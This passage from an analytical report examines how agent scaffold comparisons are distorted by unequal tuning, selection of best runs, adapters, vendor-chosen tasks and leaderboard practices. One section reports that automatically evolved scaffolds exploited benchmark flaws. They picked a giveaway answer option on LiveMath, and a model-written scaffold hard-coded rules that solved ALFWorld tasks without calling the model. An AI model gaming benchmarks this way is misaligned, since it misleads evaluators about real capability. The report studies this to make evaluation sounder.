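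The effect may depend on which part of the scaffold changes. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a study by Fan and colleagues (2026) that varied the components of one scaffold with four open-weight models. Adding planning improved the accuracy of weaker models and mainly saved money for stronger ones. The study ran each setting only once per task, so it needs repeating. A model's strength does not reliably predict how much it gains from a scaffold.

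### Why some gaps are so large

Large effects are more believable when a scaffold removes a specific obstacle, such as a tight limit on how much text the model can read at once (its context window). In Lewis (2026), better management of the conversation raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 when the window held only about 20,000 tokens. With a large window, results on the same benchmark were close. Similarly, OpenCode's response limit mattered only with a model that wrote very long responses.

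The benefit of an elaborate scaffold also depends on the kind of task. On *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests the analysis of biological data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a slightly modified minimal agent, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a scaffold called Latch. Latch's advantage over the minimal agent, 23 points overall, was largest on tasks with many steps and intermediate programs. Software repair may show smaller effects because a command line already provides nearly everything an agent needs to find a bug, change the code and run the tests. Specialist data analysis may require procedures that the model lacks or fails to use.

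Training can also fit a model to one scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) in which models fine-tuned on records of one scaffold's runs lost as much as 29 points in another, while the original models' scores changed far less. A minimal agent may therefore score badly because its tools and instructions are unfamiliar to the model. The large gap is then real, but it measures how well the model and scaffold fit together, and a model trained on the minimal agent's runs could show the opposite result.

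## How does unequal tuning effort distort a comparison?

Developers often spend weeks adjusting their own scaffold to a benchmark and then run the baseline as they found it. The reported budget covers only the final run and leaves out the tuning effort, meaning the trials, money and expert time spent adapting the system beforehand. A scaffold can therefore have the same model, tools and tokens as its baseline and still have received far more resources.

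*MemoHarness* (2026), for example, presents a scaffold that improves itself using records of earlier runs, and compares it on Terminal-Bench with four other scaffolds, used as supplied by their developers or the benchmark. Its scaffold scored 80.6%, and Codex, the best of the other four, scored 72.2%. The paper advises readers to treat its comparisons with commercial products as comparisons with a released configuration, not as controlled tests of the scaffold. That is sensible, because nobody knows what Codex would have scored after a similar amount of adjustment.

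Published numbers can exaggerate the gap between an agent and its baseline by overstating the agent's score, understating the baseline's, or both. When Kapoor and colleagues ran published agents five times each, many published scores were higher than the best of the five runs, and some published baseline scores were lower than the worst.

### Choosing the best of ten variants

Suppose a developer tries ten equally good variants of a scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, where scores from identical runs vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring variant looks about 2.3 points better than it is. Picking the highest score doesn't inflate the baseline's result if the baseline was run only once.

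The bonus depends on the number of variants and the noise. On the 45 hard tasks that Liu and Han used, a rerun changed 13% of the outcomes, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.8 points for one run.

| Equally good variants tried | Bonus with 1.5 points of noise | Bonus with 3.8 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 9.5 |

In practice some variants are better than others, so tuning does help. If the true quality of the ten variants also has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner looks 3.3 points better than the average variant, and about half of that is real. Running the winner again and reporting only the new score removes the other half. The rerun uses the same tasks, so checking whether the winner merely suits them requires tasks held out from tuning.

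*Show Your Work* (Jesse Dodge and colleagues, 2019) proposed an older remedy, which is to plot the expected best score against the number of trials. Suppose four variants scored 60, 62, 64 and 70. The expected score of one variant picked at random is 64, and the expected best of two random picks is 66 (the same variant can come up twice). A baseline that scored 65 in its only trial is 5 points behind the best variant, but at equal tuning effort it is 1 point ahead of the expected score from one trial. The calculation treats trials as random picks, so it doesn't describe an expert who learns from each failure.

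### Connecting a scaffold to the benchmark

Some of the tuning effort goes into making a scaffold work with the benchmark at all. A general assistant such as OpenClaw doesn't produce patches in the format that SWE-bench requires, so somebody has to write an adapter, a program that passes it the task and collects the result. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the adapter matters by running OpenClaw on 350 repair tasks with the same model, GLM 5.1, and two different adapters. With the bare adapter, the model had to write out the patch as text, while the full adapter let it edit the project's files and then generated the patch from the changes.

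Averaged over three runs, OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the tasks with the bare adapter and 71.2% with the full one. These figures differ slightly from those Liu and Han cite. With the bare adapter, the grader couldn't apply the patch in 69.1% of the tasks because of errors such as wrong line numbers. OpenClaw solved about 62% of the remaining tasks, so most of the gap comes from formatting rather than worse repairs.

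A researcher who connects a rival's scaffold in a hurry may therefore be measuring the adapter rather than the scaffold. Zheng and colleagues address this with a shared program that prepares the files, sends every scaffold the same task description and collects every patch in the same way. Each scaffold keeps its own instructions, tools and stopping rules, since the benchmark is meant to compare those. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) extends this idea to many benchmarks. Connecting 10 scaffolds to 20 benchmarks one pair at a time takes 200 adapters, while a common layer needs 30, one for each scaffold and each benchmark.

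### What a tuned prompt adds and costs

Prompts are the easiest part of a scaffold to tune, and the gain depends heavily on the prompt that serves as the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HotPotQA with DSPy, a framework that improves prompts automatically. The agent had to find all the Wikipedia passages needed to answer a question. The simplest prompt only stated the task, and another added instructions on how to format search queries. The other three also included worked examples, which the optimiser chose using 100 training questions. These are the averages of five runs on 200 other questions, with costs in dollars at May 2024 prices:

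| Prompt | GPT-3.5 accuracy | One-off cost | Cost per 100 questions | Llama-3-70B accuracy | One-off cost | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 43.6% | none | 0.10 | 44.8% | none | 0.19 |
| Formatting instructions | 37.7% | none | 0.07 | 52.7% | none | 0.11 |
| Examples that worked in training | 47.0% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 62.2% | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Examples from a random search | 49.5% | 2.70 | 0.38 | 61.7% | 4.82 | 0.64 |
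| Examples chosen for accuracy and low cost | 50.9% | 2.71 | 0.17 | 60.1% | 3.84 | 0.37 |

With Llama, the best optimised prompt beats the simplest prompt by 17.4 points, but formatting instructions alone account for 7.9 of those points. With GPT-3.5, the same instructions lower accuracy by 5.9 points, so the simplest prompt is the stronger baseline. A researcher can't know whether the plain prompt is stronger with or without formatting instructions until they try both.

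The table also lists the one-off cost of tuning separately from the cost of each later question. Choosing examples for both accuracy and cost cut the cost per question by more than 40% with both models, but the search cost several dollars, compared with three cents for the simplest way of choosing examples. The savings cover the search cost after about 1,300 questions, so someone who runs the agent a million times can ignore it. But on a benchmark of 200 questions, tuning the Llama prompt cost five times as much as answering all the questions, and reporting only the cost per question would leave that out.

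*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes a similar trade for an agent that approves budgets. After 23 rounds of automatic changes to the scaffold, a small model matched a leading model at 8% of the cost. The new scaffold gave the small model fewer tools and a step-by-step procedure. The leading model ran in the default scaffold, and might also have become cheaper with the same changes.

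### Tuning both sides

Giving both systems the same optimiser is a fairer test. Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, did this for a single agent and four team designs on nine benchmarks of reasoning, programming and tool use. Their optimiser, GEPA, reads records of earlier attempts and rewrites the prompts. For teams, it rewrites one agent's prompt at a time. The average scores were:

| Design | Before tuning | After tuning | Tuned design's lead over untuned single agent | Tuned design's lead over tuned single agent |
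|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.9% | 54.1% | 4.2 | – |
| Independent agents and a vote | 58.3% | 57.8% | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Agents in a chain | 58.4% | 58.9% | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Coordinator and workers | 56.2% | 57.8% | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Agents that all exchange messages | 59.0% | 61.3% | 11.4 | 7.2 |

A developer who tuned only the team would report a lead of 7.9 to 11.4 points. Tuning the single agent as well cuts each lead by 4.2 points, leaving 3.7 to 7.2. The remaining leads don't show that teamwork helps, because the teams also made more calls than the single agent. Independent agents that vote on an answer are a form of repeated sampling, and they scored 58.3% before tuning. The best tuned team scored only 3.0 points higher, and on programming tasks it also used test results to choose its answer.

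The results for individual benchmarks are noisy. Scores on SWE-bench Verified move in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests that Bai and Shi used only 30 of its tasks. The averages still suggest that the same optimiser may not tune different designs equally well. In a separate test on two benchmarks, the average result went from a gain of 2.4 points for teams of two to a loss of 2.1 points for teams of ten. A better optimiser for large teams might change the ranking.

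Gottesman, Yona and colleagues (2026), in *MULTILOOP*, found that tuning reversed the ranking of a single agent and a coordinator with subagents. They had a coding agent revise each scaffold in full, not just the prompts, over ten rounds. They tuned on ten questions from DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 hard research questions, choosing ones that all the untuned systems had failed, and tested on the other 890. The single agent fell from 68.7% to 65.5%, while the coordinator rose from 67.3% to 71.9%.

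Gottesman and colleagues traced the single agent's loss to one change by the optimiser, which cut off tool outputs after 30,000 characters. This suited the ten training questions but not the test questions. They suggest that a larger training set could have prevented this, but they kept it small because of the cost. A developer could have kept the untuned single agent, so 3.2 points is a fairer measure of the multi-agent system's lead than 6.3. Part of that lead may come from extra computation, because tuning raised the subagents' work from 152 to 250 steps per question. Gottesman and colleagues leave a comparison with equal compute to future work.

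Comparing designs before tuning them can favor the wrong one, because the workflow that does best with generic prompts may no longer be best once the prompts improve. Nair, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this rank inversion in *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation*, and their system revises workflows and prompts together for this reason.

### Automated scaffold search

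Scaffold evolution automates the developer's tuning. A model attempts a set of tasks, then the same model or a stronger one reads the records of those attempts and proposes changes to the scaffold. The program tests the new version, repeats the process and keeps the highest-scoring version. The search may run each task many times, and selecting the highest score inflates the result in the same way as choosing the best of ten variants.

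Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared this method with simpler uses of the same number of attempts. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from a minimal agent with a command line and had five attempts per task. The evolution method normally includes a component that searches for scaffolds other people have already tuned to the benchmark, which Wang and colleagues switched off. The averages over the three models were:

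| Method | Without tests | With tests, any success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Attempts that revise the previous one | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the experiment without tests, a single attempt with the starting scaffold scored 68.2%, so evolution did slightly worse than no change. With tests, Wang and colleagues also report a much wider gap, 82.0% for independent attempts against 69.7% for the evolved scaffold. But the 82.0% comes from using the benchmark's tests to choose among five attempts, while the 69.7% is the score of one attempt. When a success in any of five attempts counts for both, the gap is 3 points. The right comparison for the evolved scaffold's 69.7% is one attempt with the starting scaffold, which scored 67.6%.

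That 2.1-point gain was measured on the same tasks that guided the search. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search with 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose a version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after evolution. They see this as a sign of severe overfitting, meaning that the scaffold had adapted to the particular tasks in the search. The evidence for that is weak, because the gain on the search tasks was small and a test on 34 tasks could easily miss an improvement of a few points. Still, the result gives no good evidence of an improvement that carries over to other tasks.

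*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* reports a clearer case of selecting for luck. Three search methods designed scaffolds for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, using problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The chosen scaffolds scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 problems. Majority votes lost only about 5 points, which suggests that harder problems explain only part of the drop. All the chosen scaffolds did worse than a majority vote.

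The search methods had scored each scaffold on about 100 answers, so the winners were largely the ones with lucky runs. The paper recommends a short first test for every scaffold and a longer second test for the most promising fifth. With this procedure, even random sampling found a scaffold that did about as well as a vote of ten. Giving every scaffold the longer test would have taken about twice as much compute.

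Human effort can also enter a search through its prompt. The evolution system ShinkaEvolve comes with a prompt for packing circles into a square that includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. It found the best known packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. Six runs are too few to measure the effect, but comparing ShinkaEvolve with a system that lacks these hints would be unfair. In another problem, a better mathematical formulation by the researchers improved the results of every search method, including the simple ones, by more than the choice of method did.

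Evolution looks more useful in long games with unfamiliar rules. Wang and colleagues tested it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Revising the scaffold during each game, rather than only the approach to the game, raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that compares successive images of the game. Each run was limited to 2,000 game actions, but this limit didn't count the tokens spent on writing tools, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. The method adapts to one game at a time, and the result doesn't show that the revised scaffolds would help in other games.

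### When held-out tasks share the same flaw

Held-out tasks expose a scaffold that has memorised answers, but not one that exploits a flaw running through the whole benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separate these effects by splitting an evolved scaffold's gain into three parts:

gain = T + O + G

T, which corresponds to P(B) − P₁ in the earlier identity, is the improvement from giving the starting scaffold as much compute as the evolved one. O is the score that the evolved scaffold loses when the researchers disable shortcuts that fit only the benchmark. An AI agent looks for these shortcuts and a person checks its proposals. G is the remainder. Because the search can miss shortcuts, O is a lower bound on overfitting and G is an upper bound on real improvement.

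Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%. The 54% comes almost entirely from two of the four benchmarks, so it is not a good estimate for others. Overfitting averaged 85% of the gain on LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics questions) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), but only 3% on SWE-bench Verified and a test of creativity.

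All three evolution methods exploited a flaw in LiveMath. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. That option was always the right answer, so the evolved scaffolds selected it without solving the problem. The held-out questions had the same flaw. One small model in its evolved scaffold correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had this option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. Its overall held-out score of 60% would have looked like good evidence of mathematical ability.

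On ALFWorld, the scaffold evolved for the smallest model grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and solved every task used in the search without calling the model. Claude Opus 4.8, which proposed the changes, had written fixed rules for where objects are and how to heat, cool or clean them. The evolved scaffolds also did almost perfectly on held-out tasks, including types of task not used in the search. These rules might be useful to someone who only needs to solve ALFWorld tasks, but the results don't show that the scaffold makes a language model a better agent.

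Removing shortcuts isn't enough either. Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts or extra compute for two models on SWE-bench Verified, so they attributed the entire gain to G. But both evolved scaffolds did worse than the starting scaffold on held-out tasks. Selecting the scaffold on separate validation tasks improved the held-out score in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in 6.

How different the held-out tasks should be depends on the claim. Kapoor and colleagues propose testing a claim about one fixed type of problem on new examples of that type, and a claim about a task in everyday use under changed conditions, such as a redesigned website. They propose entirely new tasks for a claim about a whole domain, such as web browsing, and new domains for a claim about general ability. Only 5 of the 17 agent benchmarks they examined had suitable held-out data or plans for it. WebArena had neither,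 and its leading agent, STeP, contained fixed procedures for the benchmark's own tasks. For example, it opened a user's profile by adding a set ending to the web address, which would fail if the site changed its addresses.

Overlap can also come from a benchmark's own baseline. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that an official agent for τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, loads worked examples that overlap with the test tasks. A new scaffold would then be compared with a baseline that was given some of the answers.

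The same problem affects comparisons between hand-built and evolved scaffolds. Zheng and colleagues included a scaffold that had evolved on the same tasks it was later tested on. It scored 2.8 to 6.6 points higher than the scaffold it started from, depending on the model. They warn against treating this as a fair win. Even with that advantage, it ranked sixth of seven scaffolds with all three models.

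### Finding the strongest simple baseline first

*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) recommends measuring what a plain coding agent can do with the same model before crediting a more elaborate design. On 104 security-testing tasks, one plain agent's average score rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 92.3% with GPT-5.5. A new scaffold running GPT-5.5 could therefore appear 25 points better than a published GPT-5 baseline even if the scaffold itself added nothing.

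Repeated runs make the baseline stronger still. With GPT-5, the plain agent solved 77.9% of the tasks in at least one of two runs, about 10 points more than in an average run. Two specialised scaffolds still beat the plain agent running on the same model, and one also had a lower reported cost per task. A strong baseline reduces the gains developers can claim for their scaffolds, but doesn't always eliminate them.

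## What goes wrong when the seller chooses the tasks and the comparison?

A company can tune a rival's scaffold as carefully as its own and still publish a misleading comparison, because it usually chooses the tasks, the rival, the settings for both systems, and which results to publish. Each of these choices can produce an apparent lead even if every published number is correct.

### The best three scenarios of ten

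Suppose a scaffold has no effect on average but helps with some kinds of work and hinders others. Its effect across scenarios is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The company tests ten scenarios and shows customers the best three. The top three of ten draws are on average 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, for a mean of 1.07, so the scaffold appears to add about 5.3 points. In the seven scenarios that customers don't see, it lowers the score by 2.3 points on average.

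The apparent gain depends on how many scenarios the company can choose from and how few it shows:

| Scenarios tested | Scenarios shown | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Best 3 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | Best 5 | 3.7 points |
| 10 | Best 3 | 5.3 points |
| 20 | Best 3 | 7.3 points |
| 10 | Best 1 | 7.7 points |

Rerunning the three chosen scenarios would not reveal the problem, because the scaffold really does help there, whereas a variant that did well by luck loses its advantage in a rerun. In practice the two effects occur together. If noise between runs adds another 5 points of standard deviation to each scenario's result, the best three show a gain of 7.5 points, and a rerun would remove half of it.

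A company can choose its rival in the same way. If it runs five equally good rivals once each, and noise gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lowest-scoring one will look about 1.7 points worse than it is, on average.

### A tie made of two opposite results

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, gives an example of how much the mix of tasks can matter. The study compares vendor-native scaffolds, which the model's own developer supplies, with deepagents, a neutral scaffold that works with models from many companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each ran in both kinds. The 80 tasks came from a private collection of repository tasks, based on the software of Arjmandi's company, and recent programming contest problems. Each system attempted every task twice:

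| Model and tasks | Vendor-native | Neutral | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| Opus 4.8, 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Opus 4.8, 19 contest problems | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| GPT-5.5, 61 repository tasks | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 | −5.7 to +9.0 |
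| GPT-5.5, 19 contest problems | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |

Neither model shows a clear difference between the scaffolds on average. But with Opus 4.8, the scaffolds nearly tie because Anthropic's does worse on repository tasks and much better on contest problems, which made up just under a quarter of the tasks. If half the tasks had been contest problems, the same results on each type would give Anthropic's scaffold a lead of about 7 points.

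Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data. The original plan predicted that an advantage might be concentrated in certain types of task, but the number of other splits considered is no longer known. When Arjmandi shuffled the task labels at random, a contrast this large appeared only 0.3% of the time. Even with ten independent splits to choose from, at least one would show a contrast this large by chance only about 3% of the time. The pattern is therefore worth testing again, but the sizes of the two effects are very uncertain, especially with only 19 contest problems.

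The seller can also choose which measure to report. With Opus 4.8, the neutral scaffold ran into the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts, and Anthropic's did so once. Scoring only the final patch hides much of this difference, because 11 of the 32 interrupted attempts had already produced a correct fix. The neutral scaffold also cost an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task, but 58 runs have no record of token use. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which scaffold accounts for the missing spending. A seller of Anthropic's scaffold could advertise its speed and contest results, while a seller of the neutral one could advertise its results on repositories.

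Arjmandi also describes a much narrower test by a vendor, HarnessRouter, which reported that its Hermes scaffold was 1.5 to 2.1 times cheaper than scaffolds from the models' developers. HarnessRouter ran one artificial task five times per configuration and measured cost in application credits, not dollars of model use. The result may be accurate for that task, but a buyer can infer almost nothing from it about other work.

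### Zhipu's lead over Claude Code

Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, advertises that its scaffold ZCode scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code with the same model. Liu and Han trace the claim to a company post of 11 August 2026. Only ZCode was built to suit that model. In Liu and Han's own tests, Claude Code needed a compatibility layer to reach models from other companies. The layer probably did little to lower its scores, since Claude Code had no lead on the hard tasks even with Claude Opus 5.5, which doesn't need the layer.

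If the benchmark is as noisy as SWE-bench Verified, two equally good scaffolds run once each would differ by at least 2.4 points about a quarter of the time. With three runs each, they would differ by that much about 5% of the time. The claim is therefore plausible, but a single run of each scaffold would be weak evidence for it.

Zhipu discloses a lot about how it obtains the model's own benchmark scores. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists the scaffold used for each test. For Terminal-Bench 3.0, Zhipu used a specific version of Claude Code, with three attempts per task, at most 600 turns and one feature switched off. If Zhipu published the same details for the ZCode comparison, other people could repeat it.

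Evidence on whether companies' own scaffolds generally do better is mixed. When Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's scaffold, it passed 21 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the three other scaffolds. Dickson reports that DeepSeek's scaffold also cost more per attempt than any of the others. But 45 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of 2.4 points.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), by contrast, reports a result that went against its developers' own product, which makes the result more credible. The paper tests whether models can build agents for business tasks such as airline service and banking, and compares the developers' scaffold with Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code with Anthropic's models and Codex with OpenAI's models did better on average than the developers' scaffold, though not on every task. But the paper notes that the budgets were not matched, so extra computation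 could explain some of the lead.

Companies' published scores for software repair have the same problem. Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 80.9% in Anthropic's published result and 77.6% in the open-source scaffold OpenHands. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures are 76.2% and 74.2%. Guo and colleagues attribute such gaps to better prompts, selection among several candidate answers, and more computation. An open-source scaffold could also use the last two if someone paid for them.

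### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search in parallel. Anthropic reports that the system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation.

The 90.2% is presumably a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. Anthropic also chose the tasks. Its example task is to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which is easy to divide by company. Anthropic acknowledges in the post that the system does best on questions like this, with many independent directions to pursue.

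The comparison was probably most unequal in the number of tokens used. *Multi-agent research system*, a summary of the post, reports that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If these averages apply to the evaluation, the research system used nearly four times as many tokens as its baseline. A fairer baseline would be a single agent allowed to search for longer, or about four independent single-agent runs with one more call to combine their findings.

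Anthropic itself says multi-agent systems succeed mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. This is a correlation on a different benchmark, so it doesn't show how much of the 90.2% came from extra tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent* adds that upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling the previous version's token budget.

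The design could also help when the material is too long for one agent to handle well. Each subagent has its own context window and passes only the most important findings to the lead agent, as Anthropic explains in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's result is good evidence that the whole system beat its usual agent on broad searches, but it doesn't show that several agents beat one with the same budget.

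### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 games, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on its *Results* page, dated 17 November 2026. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed a special test set-up to reach this score. In the standard set-up, ARC Prize scored it at 70.3% (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

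The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model writes notes and decides which of them to carry forward. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares both at every level of reasoning effort for the previous version of the model (costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

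| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The adapted set-up scored higher and cost less at every level, so a larger budget can't explain its lead. On games that the model solved in both set-ups, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens. This is strong evidence that memory handling can make a large difference in long games, although the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two memory features it changes.

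OpenAI had argued for its settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the official test discarded the model's reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. With the features OpenAI uses in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

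Both positions are reasonable, because the set-ups measure different things. OpenAI's customers will normally have the memory features, so the adapted score is the better guide to what the product can do. The standard score shows how well a model performs with only its own notes, under the same conditions as its competitors.

Comparing scores from different test setups can exaggerate a new model's gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with the 99.9% score, although ARC Prize published both that score and the standard score of 62.7% on the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. Someone who compares the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the official test would credit the new model with a gain of 92 points. With the standard score, the gain is about 55 points, assuming the official test did not change in between.

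The choice of set-up can change which company is ahead. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, about 2 points below GPT-6.2. In the standard set-up, it scored 79%, almost 9 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

### A vote for one side only

When xAI announced its Grok 3 models in February 2025, it published a chart of scores on that year's AIME, a mathematics competition. The bars for xAI's models included majority votes over 64 answers, while the bar for OpenAI's o3-mini-high showed only single answers. xAI drew the part gained by voting in a lighter shade, so a careful reader could still find the single-answer scores. OpenAI's model was ahead on those scores, as the news site TechCrunch reported.

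Voting over 64 answers can create a large gap by itself. A model with a 60% chance of answering each problem correctly would score 60% with single answers and over 90% with the vote. The full height of xAI's bars shows what its models could do with 64 samples, but not that they were better than o3-mini-high, which might have gained as much from voting.

### Ten private versions and one public score

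Customers can't correct for results they never see. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this problem on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The votes determine each model's rating. The study found that a small group of companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied.

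In a simulation, testing ten versions and keeping the best raised the highest rating by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. By the same arithmetic as for the best of ten scenarios, this gain implies that the versions' ratings had a standard deviation of about 65 points. Companies whose versions are more alike would gain less, so the 100 points don't measure how much any of them benefited. The researchers also submitted several versions of their own to the real leaderboard and found that doing so can give an advantage even if the models are identical.

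LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that it invites every company to submit more versions, and that a company that submits fewer is not treated unfairly. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models makes no sense because nobody else can test them. Inviting every company answers part of the complaint about favoured companies. But the winning version's rating is still too high if it includes the votes that led the company to choose it. Rating the released version only on new votes would remove this inflation, and publishing the number of versions tested would show readers how much selection there was.

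*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on Chatbot Arena. New votes can't correct for this, because a version that a company chose for doing well on those formats and subjects would keep its lead there, though it might lose it elsewhere.

### How to keep the benefits of vendor tests

Companies know their own systems best, and an outsider can easily misconfigure one. OpenAI's engineers recognised that the ARC-AGI-3 test was discarding reasoning that their model needed. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the choice of adapter alone changed OpenClaw's score by more than 50 points.

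Public benchmarks also leave out much of what customers do. Anthropic developed its evaluation methods through internal work and with customers, and says evaluations reveal problems before they affect users. A company that sells research agents needs to know how they handle its customers' questions, and public benchmarks may not include similar ones.

The answers to private tasks are also harder to leak, so agents are less likely to find them online. Agents did find answers online in the runs that Liu and Han discarded. Arjmandi used code that had never been public and accepted only contest problems published more than 30 days after the latest training cutoff among the models in the study.

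To avoid selective reporting, a company should fix the list of scenarios before anyone sees a result and then report every one. If it can show only three of ten, it should draw them at random, which in the example above reduces the expected gain from 5.3 points to zero. Arjmandi's procedure for choosing tasks partly followed this approach. The 80 tasks included all 24 on which the two vendor-native systems had disagreed in a trial run, plus 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed. A code computed from each task's name determined which solved and failed tasks to include, so nobody could hand-pick them. However, disagreements made up 30% of the chosen tasks, compared with 9% of the full collection, so the averages don't describe the full collection.

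Someone outside the company should be able to confirm that the list came first. An earlier version of Arjmandi's paper described the study as preregistered, but the revised paper acknowledges that the only evidence for the plan's date was the project's own version records.

ARC Prize now handles settings well by reporting a common set-up and a company-specific one side by side, clearly labeled. A scaffold comparison could do the same by letting each developer configure its own system under a shared cost limit, and adding a run in which both systems use the same settings. The rival's developer should have a chance to check the configuration before the test, since the company running the test has little reason to look for mistakes that hurt a competitor.

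When the tasks are secret, an independent person needs to inspect them or run the test. Arjmandi releases the testing software and summary results, keeps the tasks private, and offers to show them to a review committee under a confidentiality agreement. A vendor could do the same with customer data if its customers agree. The reviewer could then check whether the tasks resemble the customers' work and whether the rival had the tools it needed, without putting the answers online.

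## When is equal compute the wrong control?

Most scaffolds that raise a score cost more than the plain model, although the memory features that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also lowered its costs. Developers of the more expensive scaffolds can object to any test at equal compute by arguing that their scaffolds are meant to spend more. A single call stops when it has an answer, even with most of its budget left, as in Tran and Kiela's experiment. A minimal agent has to stop when its history fills the context window, however much money is left. A scaffold that summarises the history, checks the result and tries another approach can keep working. On this view, a researcher who limits the scaffold to the price of one call removes the effect they want to measure.

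### Curves that cross

Suppose three systems run the same model. The first is a minimal agent, the second is the same agent with a better prompt, and the third is a scaffold that reviews its work and starts again when it gets stuck. Their pass rates depend on how much they may spend:

| Budget per task | Minimal agent | Better prompt | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| $2 | 46% | 51% | 38% |
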